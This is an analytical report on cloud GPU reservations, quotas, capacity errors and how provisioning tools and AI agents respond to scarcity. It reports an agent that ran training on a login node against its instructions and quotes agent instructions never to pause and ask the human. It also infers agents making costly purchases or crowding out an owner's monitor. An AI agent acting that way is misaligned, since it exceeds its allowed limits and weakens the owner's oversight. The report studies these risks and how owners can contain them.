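This is awkward for automated systems, which often create cloud resources and later delete them. Pulumi is a program that creates and deletes resources based on a written description of what the customer wants. It can buy a Capacity Block, but its "destroy" command can't undo the purchase. According to Pulumi, the command only removes the block from Pulumi's records. An agent that bought a block by mistake and then ran the command would save no money, and its records would no longer list the block.

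### What a large block costs

In July 2026, AWS charged $41.528 an hour for a machine with eight H100s in its US regions, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The largest single block, 64 machines, has 512 GPUs. For 24 hours it costs

64 machines × 24 hours × $41.528 = $63,787

In London or Tokyo, the same block costs about $58,000. AWS doesn't offer 64-machine blocks for every instance type in every region.

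The current US price is 32% higher than in March 2025, when AWS charged $31.464 an hour for this machine in Ohio and the same block would have cost about $48,300. Machines with H200s also became more expensive. One type, the p5e.48xlarge, went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions in January 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. A second increase in July, of about 20% according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), brought the p5e.48xlarge to $47.76. AWS scheduled another price update for October. A customer who has already bought a block keeps the old price, even if the block starts after an increase.

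Blocks are still cheaper than running on-demand machines for the full day. Sixty-four on-demand machines would cost about $84,500 at the lowest list price of $55.04 an hour, compared with $63,787 for the block. But if the machines started by mistake and the owner stopped them after an hour, the on-demand bill would be about $3,500, while the block costs the full amount even if nobody launches a machine in it.

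A mistake about the length could be far more expensive. Reserving 64 machines for the maximum of 182 days would cost about $11.6 million, if AWS had such a block to offer. AWS schedules a block only after the payment goes through, and a charge that large would probably fail on an ordinary company card, though one for $63,787 might not. Customers can't rely on the bill to catch the mistake in time, because they often can't see their spending until the next business day, and by then they can't cancel.

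### How reservations count towards quotas

Immediate reservations don't let a customer exceed a quota. AWS counts reserved machines against the on-demand quota even while they are idle. A customer with quota for two machines who is already running one can reserve only one more. Azure also requires quota to create a reservation. It doesn't check quota again when the customer starts a reserved machine, because the reservation has already used that quota.

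Capacity Blocks are different. AWS's documentation states that machines in a block "don't count against your On-Demand Instances limits". If an account's on-demand quota allows q machines and it has bought blocks containing k machines, the most it can run at once, leaving aside spot machines, is

q + k

With immediate reservations, an account can still run no more machines than its on-demand quota allows. A scheduled block adds to that limit, so an account with quota for one eight-H100 machine could run 65 of them on a day when it had a block of 64.

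AWS has separate quotas for Capacity Blocks, and a new account can't buy any until AWS raises them. AWS Fundamentals, a site about Amazon's cloud, lists a default of zero for each family of GPU machine, both for a single account and for a whole organisation. On AWS re:Post, a customer reported being refused because the account's existing service limits were not sufficient to use Capacity Blocks. One reply advised the customer to check the quota for the instance type they wanted to launch. That advice could easily lead them to the on-demand quota, and raising it would not help.

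*キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024), from the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, explains how AWS counts these quotas. The quota is measured in vCPUs and covers all blocks of one instance family active at the same time in a region. An eight-H100 machine has 192 vCPUs, so ten of them need a quota of 1,920, and a full block of 64 needs 12,288. The quota applies across all of an organisation's accounts, and the management account, which administers the others, determines its value.

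These quotas limit how many machines are active at once, but not for how long. The quota that permits a $63,787 block for one day also permits the $11.6 million block for 182 days. The quotas also don't limit the number of purchases over time, so a customer could buy one block after another.

Google requires no GPU quota to reserve GPUs in calendar mode. An eligible project with a GPU quota of zero could book 80 machines in one request, or 640 GPUs if each machine has eight. Quotas still apply to resources outside the reservation, such as disks and IP addresses. A customer who doesn't check the disk quota could end up paying for reserved GPU machines that won't start.

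| Reservation | Uses ordinary GPU quota? | Other limits on size |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, immediate | Yes, even when idle | None beyond the quota |
| AWS, future-dated | Yes, even before it starts | At least 32 vCPUs |
| AWS Capacity Block | No | Separate vCPU quotas, zero by default, plus the caps of 64 and 256 machines |
| Azure, immediate | Yes | Only some machine sizes |
| Google calendar mode | No | 80 machines per request |

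Because of these exemptions, a team that needs 64 machines for one week doesn't have to ask for an on-demand quota of 64, which would remain long after the week was over. But an owner who keeps an account's GPU quota low may not realise that the account can still book machines. On AWS, it can do so only after someone has raised the block quota. On Google, no GPU quota limits these bookings, so the owner has to rely on permissions to control them.

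### Withholding permission to buy

Cloud providers treat buying a reservation and launching a machine as separate operations, so an owner can allow an agent to do one but not the other. On AWS, an organisation can do this for many accounts at once with a service control policy, which restricts the operations its member accounts can carry out. Frichette's *Prevent Expensive AWS API Actions with SCPs* provides a policy that blocks about 40 operations that can lead to large bills, including purchases of Capacity Blocks, Reserved Instances and Savings Plans. It also blocks Capacity Block extensions, which the owner might otherwise overlook.

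Frichette warns that the policy isn't foolproof. It doesn't block immediate capacity reservations, though this gap is fairly small because an agent can reserve only as much as its on-demand quota allows, and the owner can cancel. The policy also doesn't cover SageMaker operations, so an account can still buy a training plan, which is another large advance purchase. An owner who wants to prevent all scheduled purchases has to block that operation too. Since the policy applies only to member accounts, an agent shouldn't have keys to the organisation's management account.

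An organisation can have one account buy blocks and another use them, instead of banning purchases entirely. AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026) announced this option for instance blocks in February. According to AWS, the buyer pays up front and remains the owner, while the other accounts can launch machines in the block on a first-come, first-served basis. A person could control the buying account and give the agent access only to one of the others. If several agents share a block this way, one could use all of its capacity.

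Google has a role called Compute Future Reservation Admin for managing calendar bookings. Google Cloud's *Delete a future reservation request in calendar mode* lists a separate permission for cancelling them. An owner could therefore let an agent cancel unnecessary bookings, within Google's deadlines, without letting it create new ones. A project can share its reservation with up to 100 others in the organisation, but only the project that made the booking can cancel it.

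Azure, too, requires separate permissions for creating a reservation and creating a virtual machine. The financial risk is smaller on Azure because the customer can delete an on-demand reservation at any time.

### A reserved pool as the ceiling

An owner who wants an agent to run at most four machines can reserve four and block it from starting any others. A fifth machine then fails to launch even if the region has free machines.

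According to AWS, a machine launched with the capacity-reservations-only setting runs only in reserved capacity, and the launch fails if none is available. AWS's *CapacityReservationSpecification* describes the same option for Auto Scaling groups, which start and stop machines automatically to match demand. Because the setting is part of the launch request, an agent that writes its own requests could leave it out, perhaps because it copied an example that didn't include it. By default, AWS would then start the machine on demand if no matching reservation had room. The setting is therefore more reliable when a program under the owner's control sends the requests on the agent's behalf.

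What happens when reserved capacity is full can also depend on whether the launch request names one reservation or a group. According to an older edition of AWS's instructions, a launch that names a single full reservation fails, but one that names a full group runs on demand. An owner who tested the first case and then switched to a group would no longer have been limited to reserved capacity, and no error message would have shown the change.

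Quotas are a firmer way to do this, because the provider enforces them regardless of what the request contains. Machines in a Capacity Block don't use on-demand quota, so an account with GPU quotas of zero for both on-demand and spot machines should be able to run GPUs only in a block. AWS Fundamentals lists zero as the default for both, so a new account already has this arrangement.

AWS would refuse to create an immediate reservation under a quota of zero. The owner can instead set the quota to exactly the size of the reservation. If both are four machines, the reservation uses up the whole quota even when idle, and AWS refuses any further on-demand launch in that family.

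The same approach works on Azure, where customers can run more machines than they have reserved. Azure's documentation gives the example of a customer who reserves two machines and then starts a third against the same reservation. Azure allows this if the customer has unused quota and Azure has the hardware. With a quota of two, the third launch would fail. Azure also counts stopped machines toward the quota, so an agent with no spare quota might have to delete a stopped machine before starting a replacement.

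A Google project with no GPU quota should be able to run GPUs only in its calendar reservations, as with an AWS block. On Google, the owner must also deny the agent permission to create reservations. Otherwise the agent could reserve more GPUs, and GPU quota would not prevent it.

| Reservation | Quota settings that make the pool the ceiling | What the agent must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
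| AWS Capacity Block | On-demand and spot GPU quotas of zero | Buy blocks, extensions or training plans |
| AWS or Azure, immediate | On-demand quota equal to the reservation, spot quota of zero | Raise its quota |
| Google calendar mode | All GPU quotas of zero | Create bookings |

These settings follow from the providers' published quota rules, and an owner can test them by filling the pool and attempting one more launch. Only a quota error confirms that the ceiling works, because a launch that fails with a capacity error might have succeeded if a machine had been free.

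The test is especially worthwhile if the agent uses provisioning software. SkyPilot's *Using Reservations* explains how to combine reserved machines with on-demand and spot ones, so a job can keep growing after it fills the reservation. This helps someone who wants as many GPUs as possible, but it defeats the purpose of a ceiling unless quotas block the extra machines in every region. Even then, the ceiling doesn't apply to any other account or cloud for which the agent has credentials.

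A reserved pool costs money even if the agent never starts a machine, while an on-demand quota costs nothing until one runs. At the July 2026 US price, four eight-H100 machines in a Capacity Block cost about $27,900 for a week. In return, AWS sets the hardware aside for the owner and, provided that the agent can't buy an extension, shuts the machines down on a set date.

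## What provisioning software and AI agents do after a capacity error

A customer without a reserved pool can get a capacity error at any launch. A person might try again the next morning, but software usually reacts at once, and how it reacts affects both the bill and the number of machines the account ends up with.

| Response | Effect on cost | Effect on machines held |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and repeat the request | None for a single machine, but a partly filled cluster costs money while it waits | None at first, though a script that keeps what it catches can fill the quota |
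| Try another zone in the region | Usually little | One machine, under the same quota |
| Try another region or cloud | A different price, plus the cost of moving data | One machine, under a separate quota |
| Accept another machine type | Can be several times higher or lower | More machines, if the substitute is smaller |
| Switch from spot to on-demand | Up to about ten times the spot price | One machine, which the customer can keep for longer |
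| Book machines for a later date | On AWS, the full price in advance | None now, a fixed number later |
| Stop and ask a person | None, apart from the delay | None |

AWS tells SageMaker customers who get a capacity error to retry later. Those who can't wait can try another region, zone or machine type, including a larger machine in the same family. A larger machine costs more and uses more of the vCPU quota.

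A substitute can be much more expensive. In one example from SkyPilot's *Auto-provisioning GPUs*, the user will accept eight GPUs of any of four models. The cheapest offer is eight L4s on Google at $7.98 an hour, and the most expensive is eight A100s on AWS at $32.77. If the three cheaper offers were unavailable, the same request would cost about four times as much.

### A request that moved from Google to AWS

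SkyPilot fails over automatically, trying all of the cheapest cloud's regions before moving to the next cheapest cloud. If the user names a region, it tries only that region.

SkyPilot's documentation includes a log from February 2022 in which a user asks for one machine with eight V100s:

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:39:59 | Google, us-central1-a | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED after 18 seconds |
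| 16:42:15 | AWS, three zones in us-east-2 | InsufficientInstanceCapacity after 11 seconds |
| 16:42:26 | AWS, four zones in us-west-2 | Machine ready at 16:47:04 |

The search took about seven minutes, and the user did nothing after typing the command. The account got only one machine because SkyPilot tries locations one at a time and stops at the first success. A program that sent all the requests at once could have gotten several.

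The log is probably abridged. SkyPilot reports that every Google region failed, but the log shows only one Google attempt, followed by a gap of nearly two minutes. AWS's error message for us-east-2a included a suggestion to try us-east-2b, yet SkyPilot reported errors in all three zones. Either the suggestion was already out of date or us-east-2b returned a different error that the log omits.

SkyPilot also tries another region or cloud when an account has run out of quota in one. The launch fails only after the request has failed in every location SkyPilot is allowed to use.

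### Retrying without a limit

SkyPilot's *Command Line Interface* lists an option, `--retry-until-up`, that makes the program retry indefinitely. EC2 Auto Scaling, AWS's tool for keeping a group of machines at a set size, automatically retries after a capacity error until a machine becomes available, according to an answer on AWS re:Post. A customer who starts a machine in another region instead of waiting should also reduce the group's target size, or AWS may later start a second, unneeded machine.

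Retries can also multiply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a language model in an agent, warns about this for failed calls to the model. The same can happen with requests for machines. If an agent makes five attempts, its provisioning tool makes five for each of those, and the cloud's code library makes five for each of the tool's, the provider receives 125 requests. The AWS error in the 2022 log includes "reached max retries: 0", so AWS's library was not adding retries to SkyPilot's in that case.

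Waiting only helps if the shortage will end without intervention. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 GPUs that needed 60 machines at once. After engineers replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so some machines could not rejoin the pool. Automatic retries failed for hours and would have kept failing until someone fixed the licences. The paper recommends lengthening the interval between retries from 10 to 20 to 40 minutes, and recommends that the system stop retrying and notify the operators when an error needs outside support. A public cloud's capacity error gives the customer much less information for deciding whether to keep retrying.

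### How autoscalers avoid exhausted machine types

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and each pod needs a machine with enough free processors, memory and GPUs. If no machine in the cluster has enough, a program called an autoscaler starts another machine.

Cluster Autoscaler, the traditional tool, adds machines to pools that each contain a single machine type. If the provider runs out of that type, the pod stays pending unless the owner has already set up a pool of another type. Microsoft's *Navigating Capacity Challenges on AKS with Node Auto Provisioning* (2025) notes that an owner may need a separate pool for every combination of type and zone.

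Azure's Node Auto Provisioning is built on Karpenter, an open-source autoscaler that chooses machines based on what the waiting pods need. It first checks whether the pods fit on existing machines and, if they don't, searches the machine types that the owner allows. When Azure refuses one type, it tries another, and it returns an error only if none of the allowed types is available. Microsoft recommends allowing a broad range of types, which makes a launch more likely to succeed but the bill harder to predict. It advises owners who need strict control over machine types to avoid the feature.

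Karpenter also keeps a temporary list of what has recently run out. In the AWS version, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, each entry combines a machine type, a zone, and whether the request was for spot or on-demand. Karpenter ignores a combination while it is listed. After a refusal for a spot machine in one zone, it can still try the same type in another zone, or on demand in the same zone. If the owner's settings allow both spot and on-demand, the next attempt could succeed with an on-demand machine at a much higher price.

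Entries in the Azure version expire after three minutes, as pkg.go.dev shows, and Karpenter removes expired ones every ten seconds. Karpenter therefore sends at most about 20 requests an hour for an exhausted combination, while a script that tries every ten seconds sends 360. But Karpenter can miss a machine that comes free soon after a refusal. If Karpenter and that script competed for the same machines and sent their requests at random times, the script would get about 18 out of every 19.

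Arvados, a system for running scientific workflows, handles capacity errors and quota errors differently. According to Arvados' *Bug #20984*, after a capacity error its scheduler stops requesting the affected machine type and skips the jobs that need it. After a quota error, it waits until it has shut down one of its own machines, of any type, before treating quota as available again. This difference fits the causes of the errors, because shutting down a machine frees quota but may not relieve a shortage of another type.

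### Instructions for coding agents

Provisioning tools now come with written instructions for AI agents, often called skills. SkyPilot's skill covers shortages in one line of a troubleshooting table, which tells the agent to list acceptable GPU types or try different regions and clouds if a GPU is not available. For lost spot machines and quota problems, the skill recommends managed jobs, which SkyPilot restarts automatically.

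The skill tells the agent to ask the user which GPU to use if the user hasn't specified one, but the agent can list several acceptable types instead. SkyPilot discourages agents from choosing a cloud or region because its software looks for the cheapest. An agent that follows this advice may never see a capacity error, because SkyPilot has already found a machine elsewhere by the time it reports back.

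Failover can also turn free computing into paid computing. One sample request that SkyPilot suggests is to try the user's own cluster first, through the job-queuing program Slurm, and "fall back to AWS if it's full". A job submitted while the cluster is full could therefore lead to an AWS bill.

To limit the cost of forgotten machines, the skill recommends a dry run before launch and automatic shutdown when a machine is idle. But if an error occurs while SkyPilot is starting the machines, copying data or installing software, it keeps the cluster despite the shutdown setting so that someone can investigate. An agent working overnight might leave such a cluster running until morning.

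Kueue, which queues jobs on Kubernetes, is more cautious. It has experimental skills for investigating stuck jobs, and its *Troubleshooting with Agent Skills* requires a human to supervise the agent and check its findings before acting on them. SkyPilot's instructions for overnight research, by contrast, tell the agent to keep at most four clusters running and delete idle ones, but also to work indefinitely and never "pause to ask the human if you should continue". The sample launch command includes `-y`, which skips SkyPilot's request for confirmation. These instructions are about continuing the research and don't mention shortages, but an agent that took them literally would be unlikely to stop and ask when no GPU was free.

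### SkyPilot's 16-GPU test

In March 2026, SkyPilot published the results of its overnight test with Claude Code. The agent submitted roughly 910 experiments on 13 H100s and 3 H200s, and about 700 produced valid results. The task file accepted either GPU model, and SkyPilot picked whichever was free, so the agent didn't choose the mix and only noticed that the GPUs differed after a few rounds of experiments.

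Mixing H100s and H200s affected the results. Each experiment trained a small language model for five minutes, and an H200 completed about 9% more training steps in that time. According to SkyPilot, identical settings therefore scored about 0.005 better on an H200. The agent improved the score by 0.029 in total, but after the first 200 experiments it gained no more than 0.004 in any single phase of its search, which is less than the difference between the GPUs. Until the agent noticed this difference, it could have credited its own changes with gains that came from faster hardware. Some rankings also changed with the hardware, and one setting sometimes won on H100s but consistently lost on H200s. Accepting another machine type can therefore make a comparison unreliable, even at the same price, unless someone records which machine produced each result.

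SkyPilot's own team ran the test on its existing Kubernetes clusters, and the agent got all 16 GPUs it was allowed. The test therefore doesn't show what an agent does when a cloud provider refuses its requests.

### What agents have done when GPUs were scarce

There appears to be no published study or incident report from 2025 or 2026 that records what an AI agent did after getting a capacity error from a public cloud.

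Tests of agents that manage cloud machines have mostly looked at skills other than handling capacity errors. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) had agents create one virtual machine, then three on a shared network, and checked whether they took the right steps. *InfraBench* (2026) has 12 tasks in areas such as repair and cleanup, and leaves scenarios that depend on a real cloud's resource controls for a later version. The hardware trial in *EnvAgent* covered 20 software projects, but the paper doesn't report what happened if Chameleon had no matching machine available.

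The closest evidence comes from a shared cluster. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked for about ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition model. It submitted about 150 jobs through Slurm and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Waiting in the queue was often the longest part of an experiment.

The agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones and drew false conclusions about their results. The researchers fixed this with a small program that reduced Slurm's output to "queued", "running" or "finished". Early in the project, the agent also tried to train a model on the login computer, which people use to prepare jobs, even though its instructions prohibited this. The paper mentions one violation in one place and two in another. The researchers had to add a program that blocked training on that computer.

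The agent may have run the command in the wrong place, and Safdar and Saadeldin don't claim that it was trying to get around the queue. A queued job keeps its place without any action from the agent, but after a capacity error the agent or its software has to decide whether to try again.

In other projects, agents lost GPUs but did not have to replace them. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of four agents a machine with eight GPUs for 104 hours. The computing platform took back three of the machines during the run. The outages lasted 11 to 69 minutes each, and the agents lost a total of 23 GPU-hours of work. The operator, a role separate from the research agents, was responsible for recovering the machines, and the agents resumed from their saved records.

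Lambda's *What happens when Claude Code gets an experiment tracker* describes an agent that used a GPU company's spare H100s through a queue that allowed at most eight jobs at once. If a colleague submitted more important work, the queue cancelled the agent's experiment and ran it again later. The broker in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* also takes back GPUs when the company's main products need them, while the agent keeps running. In all these cases, someone other than the agent decided in advance what would happen when GPUs ran short.

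Thomas (2026) used a coding agent to write a script that waits for a GPU on Lambda, which, unlike the big clouds, lets customers look up which machine types are available. The script, which had found nothing after six hours, checks until the chosen type appears, then starts one machine and messages Thomas. This design is cautious, but Thomas had already decided to wait, so it doesn't show what the agent would have chosen.

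### What an experiment would have to vary

An experiment on this question would need to control when machines are available, for example by using a simulated cloud that returns the providers' real error codes on a schedule.

| What to vary | Possible settings | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Type of refusal | Quota error or capacity error, at the same point in the same task | Whether the agent treats a limit someone set differently from a shortage |
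| Length of the shortage | Ten minutes, several hours, or the whole run | Whether the agent gives up, and how many machines it takes when supply returns |
| Alternatives | Other regions, more expensive machines, advance bookings | How much it will spend to avoid waiting |
| Instructions | A machine limit, a budget, a deadline, permission to ask | Which instructions it still follows under pressure |
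| Tools | Direct access to the cloud, or a program such as SkyPilot | Whether the agent or the tool makes the choice |

Some runs should have plenty of machines throughout, because an agent that holds 12 machines after a shortage might have rented 12 anyway. The researchers would need to record every request, how many machines the agent held, how many were idle, how much it spent, and whether it told its user about any substitution. They should also check whether it requested more quota or used another account's credentials without permission.

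Such an experiment doesn't need real GPUs. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated GPUs that replay recorded training runs with their original timing and results. Without extra help, the agents left the GPUs idle 26% of the time and spent another 22% on work that the answer didn't need. Telling them to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%, so researchers can't assume that telling agents to use scarce GPUs well will have the intended effect. Each task had a fixed number of GPUs, which a test of shortages would have to change.

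Testing every combination of two types of refusal, three lengths of shortage and two sets of instructions ten times would take 120 runs. One 19-hour run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost Pakhomov and colleagues about $2 in model usage, and with their planning software most models cost less than $15 a run. At those rates, 120 runs would cost between $240 and $1,800. Each run would take hours because the simulated jobs run at their recorded speed, but all the runs could happen at the same time.

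## Why a released GPU may not come back

A capacity error can also affect a customer who already has a machine. When the customer stops an instance, the provider takes back the hardware and may rent it to someone else. Starting the instance again is a new request for hardware, which can fail like any other. IONOS's *Features and Benefits*, a guide to the German cloud provider's GPU machines, warns that other customers may use the returned GPUs and that the instance may then fail to start. AWS returns the same InsufficientInstanceCapacity error for a restart as for a first launch.

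### What a stop releases

According to Google Cloud's *Stop or restart a Compute Engine instance*, a stopped instance keeps its attached disks, settings and IP addresses. It loses whatever was in memory, and it can restart only if its zone has enough free resources.

On Azure, a machine in the "Stopped" state keeps its place on a server, and Microsoft charges for it as if it were running. A "Deallocated" machine loses its place, and the customer pays only for extras such as disks. Shutting down the operating system from inside the machine puts it in the "Stopped" state, so an agent that does this keeps the GPU but saves no money. On Google, the same command stops the instance, so restarting it requires available hardware. The shutdown also erases any Local SSDs, which are fast disks attached to the server.

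Restarting a stopped AWS machine can be harder than launching a new one. Someone launching a new machine can leave the zone unspecified, but a stopped machine is tied to its zone, according to an answer to *Instance failing to start from stopped state with error insufficient capacity*. The owner can change the machine type, or copy the disk and start a new machine in another zone.

On Brev, NVIDIA's service for renting GPUs from several clouds, a stopped instance can restart only with the same GPU type, provider and region, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Instances*. If no matching GPU is free, the owner can't reach the instance's data and has to either wait or delete the instance and lose the data.

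Machines that are already running are much safer. A 2021 reply in *ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED for GPU based resources in all Zones*, a Google discussion, explains that this error applies only to new requests. A provider can still stop a running machine, for example because it expects the server to fail, but this is rare for on-demand machines.

### Users who could not restart their machines

Atatrah (2026), in *Failed to start virtual machine*, had switched an Azure GPU machine off and on every day for a long time, but in March 2026 it would no longer start. The account's limit of four processors was high enough, and a Microsoft moderator attributed the failure to a lack of free T4 GPUs. Six days earlier, KUPS (2026), in *This issue happens when I stop/deallocate the VM*, had reported the same error on another Azure GPU machine and asked whether it would be better to keep the machine allocated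 from then on.

In *Unable to Create Instance with NVIDIA T4 GPU in Any Region/Zone*, a Google customer, vulture903, tried many zones before getting a machine with one T4 in Salt Lake City. The customer stopped it after only a few hours. Trying to restart it returned ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED, although the quotas were in order.

These cases show that restarts can fail, but not how often. Atatrah's daily restarts had worked until then, so the risk on any one day may have been small. The threads also don't record how long the owners waited. In the guide *Demystifying On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, Microsoft engineer KenHooverMSFT (2026) suggests a script that keeps trying to reserve a machine, and warns that it may have to run for days or even weeks.

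### When stopping is no longer reversible

Stopping a machine is normally safe because the owner can start it again. Someone unsure whether a machine is still needed can stop it and see whether anyone complains. During a shortage, the owner may then be unable to restart it for an unknown time, even though the disks and data are intact.

For a break of a few hours, NVIDIA recommends stopping the instance, since the same capacity will probably still be there afterward. For a night or a weekend, it recommends caution and saving important work elsewhere before stopping. For several days or more, it recommends deleting the instance, because a stopped one ties the customer to one provider and region. Deleting can therefore leave the customer with more options if the data is already stored elsewhere.

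An owner can make sure a machine can be restarted after a stop by attaching a capacity reservation while it is still running, though this costs as much as leaving it on. According to KenHooverMSFT, Azure can assign the reservation to the place the machine already occupies, so it doesn't have to find another. However, one of the two Azure plug-ins for Terraform, a program for managing cloud resources, always stops and restarts a running machine to attach the reservation. During a shortage, that restart could presumably fail too.

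#### An idle experiment

For most experiments, a failed restart means a delay. The code and saved results are on disk, so the researcher can work on something else or switch to a different GPU if that won't spoil the comparison.

It isn't practical to stop the machine at every pause, though. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed how Adobe's researchers used GPUs in interactive programming sessions in 2021. Half of their training tasks followed the previous one within five minutes. Longer breaks matter more for the bill. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to AI models and released a model's GPUs whenever no request had arrived for 60 seconds, which freed 47.8% of the GPU time. The median release lasted only 62 seconds, but releases of more than an hour made up 59% of the freed time. These requests went to live services, not experiments, but if experiments have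 a similar pattern, an owner could get much of the saving from a few long stops, with few restarts that could fail.

#### A production service

KenHooverMSFT describes a customer who shut down a firewall machine on Azure to change its configuration, which should have taken a few minutes. The machine failed to start again because Azure lacked capacity, and every system that depended on it lost its connection until the customer got it running. The machine probably had no GPU, but a GPU service would face the same problem. Stopping a production service during a shortage is therefore unsafe unless a replacement is already running or reserved.

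#### An agent that shuts machines down to save money

Cloud companies already automate cost savings. In June, AWS (2026) previewed an agent that identifies idle resources and can open tickets for engineers, so a person can still object before anything stops. Timed schedules stop machines without an engineer's review, and Google Cloud's *Scheduling a VM instance to start and stop* warns that a machine might not start at its scheduled time if resources are short. In January, AWS (2026) added an option to its scheduling tool to retry a failed start with other machine types.

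No AI agent stopped the machines in the cases above, so what follows is inference. An agent that measures success only by the bill would count a machine that never restarts as a success, because it costs nothing. The owner would notice the loss only when someone needed the machine. An agent might also stop ten machines in one zone on the same evening, and because shortages affect a whole zone, all ten could fail to start the next morning.

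In a shortage, a person may be unable to restart an instance that an agent has stopped. Google has separate permissions for stopping and starting an instance, so an owner might give an agent only the permission to stop instances, assuming that a person can always start them again. The agent could then take a whole project offline without any permission that looks dangerous.

### When it pays to keep an idle machine

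An owner who knows that a restart can fail has a reason to leave the machine on. Keeping it is cheaper on average if

p × L > c × t

where p is the chance of failing to get it back, L is the loss from being without it, c is its hourly price and t is the number of idle hours. L should leave out the rent the owner saves while the machine is missing.

The table uses invented losses and the lowest AWS list price given earlier for an eight-H100 machine, $55.04 an hour. At that price, leaving the machine idle costs about $771 for a 14-hour night and $3,412 for a 62-hour weekend.

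| Loss if the machine doesn't come back | Keep it overnight if p is above | Keep it over a weekend if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (an idle experiment) | Never worth keeping | Never worth keeping |
| $5,000 (a project with a deadline) | 15% | 68% |
| $50,000 (a production service) | 1.5% | 6.8% |

The length of the shortage matters as much as its likelihood. If the experiment loses $500 a day without the machine, a ten-day shortage makes L $5,000, and even the researcher should keep the machine overnight if p is above 15%. Owners usually know neither p nor how long a shortage will last, so they have to guess, and someone whose restart has just failed will probably guess high.

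Practitioner advice fits the formula. In *How to Deal With Capacity Issues in Microsoft Azure*, written for the consultancy Intercept, Kroeze (2025) lists "No more autoscaling" as the first solution. Kroeze considers it safer during a shortage to keep machines running than to release them when demand is low. The advice covers Azure machines in general, and GPUs are often harder to replace.

#### Evidence that customers hoard GPUs

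The most direct report is *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent. In early 2026, it found that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out and that customers who had them were unwilling to give them up even as prices rose. SemiAnalysis talks to many buyers and sellers, but it doesn't report how many of these GPUs were idle, and a customer who uses a machine all day isn't hoarding it in the formula's sense.

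Companies that sell tools for reducing waste make stronger claims. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* covers a report that puts average GPU utilisation at 5% and argues that hoarding makes sense for each company but worsens the shortage. Debo Ray, founder of the infrastructure company DevZero, told TechNewsWorld about clusters with 96 GPUs running at 23% utilisation. Ray thinks holding on to capacity makes sense when it is "genuinely hard to get back", and that companies pay for idle infrastructure mainly out of fear.

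Low utilisation doesn't prove, however, that users hold on to GPUs for fear of not getting them back. Carver and colleagues found that Adobe's reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time in 2021, well before the current shortage. Nearly 70% of the GPUs were idle for their entire session. Carver and colleagues attribute this to platforms that tie GPUs to a session from start to finish, and to users who don't bother to shut their sessions down. Some GPUs are presumably idle in 2026 for the same reasons.

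In *GFS*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "GPU hoarding" to describe working jobs that hold GPUs for a long time. In the cluster of 10,365 GPUs that they studied in October 2024, large language models had made jobs much longer. The longest 1% ran for at least 19.8 days, 21 times the figure for 2020, so GPUs came free less often. The study is evidence that long holding worsens scarcity, but it provides little evidence about idle machines.

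Some customers sublet GPUs they don't need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A customer on a long contract still owes rent after returning a machine, so returning it saves nothing, but subletting it brings in money. SemiAnalysis had also heard of customers who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts.

### How held machines affect everyone else

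Hoarding alone can create a shortage. Suppose a zone has 100 machines and 120 customers who each need one for 12 hours a day, half of them by day and half by night. If everyone stops their machine after use, only 60 are busy at once and nobody gets a capacity error. If everyone keeps their machine, the first 100 customers take them all and the other 20 can't get one, even though about 50 machines are idle at any moment. Those 20 failures then give the other customers a good reason to keep their machines. It is not known how much of the real shortage comes from hoarding.

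Crowding out on shared clusters is better documented. In the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, jobs that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as jobs that needed one. Long jobs were only part of the cause. On average, over a quarter of the cluster's A100s were unallocated, but the scheduler had left free GPUs scattered where large jobs couldn't use them. The share of low-priority jobs that lost their GPUs peaked at 93.5% at the busiest times, between 10 a.m. and noon, compared with 2.3% at quiet times.

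AI agents may hold GPUs between tasks to avoid setting up a new environment each time. Goyal, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Firepool*, describe how LinkedIn shares GPUs among coding agents and training programs. An agent's GPU job often finishes in seconds, but preparing a fresh environment takes at least 20 to 35 seconds. Permanent workers avoid this wait but leave GPUs idle between jobs. Firepool lets a program keep its environment for a limited time and caps how many GPUs can be held this way. When the cap blocks a waiting job, Firepool takes back GPUs whose holds have expired or exceed what their owner needs. In local and simulated tests, holding GPUs only for about as long as the agents' pauses used roughly half the capacity of an always-on pool. The design addresses the risk of one program starving the others, though Goyal and colleagues don't report that this has happened.

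An on-demand customer of a public cloud has no such arbiter. Suppose an agent has filled its account's GPU quota, and the owner needs a GPU machine to restore a failed service or to run a model that monitors the agent. The owner's launch fails with a quota error, even if the region has spare machines. This case is inferred from rules the providers publish. The owner can stop one of the agent's machines, which on AWS frees the quota at once. But the hardware goes back to AWS, and another customer's retry script may get it first, leaving the owner with one machine fewer and without the one they needed.

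If the agent's machines were in a capacity reservation, any machine the owner stopped would stay reserved for the account. On a company's own cluster, the owner could give the monitoring job a high priority so that it displaces the agent's work. A monitor run at low priority to save money would be among the first jobs to lose their GPUs when the cluster is busiest, which may be when the agents are busiest too.

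## Does scarcity work as a safety limit?

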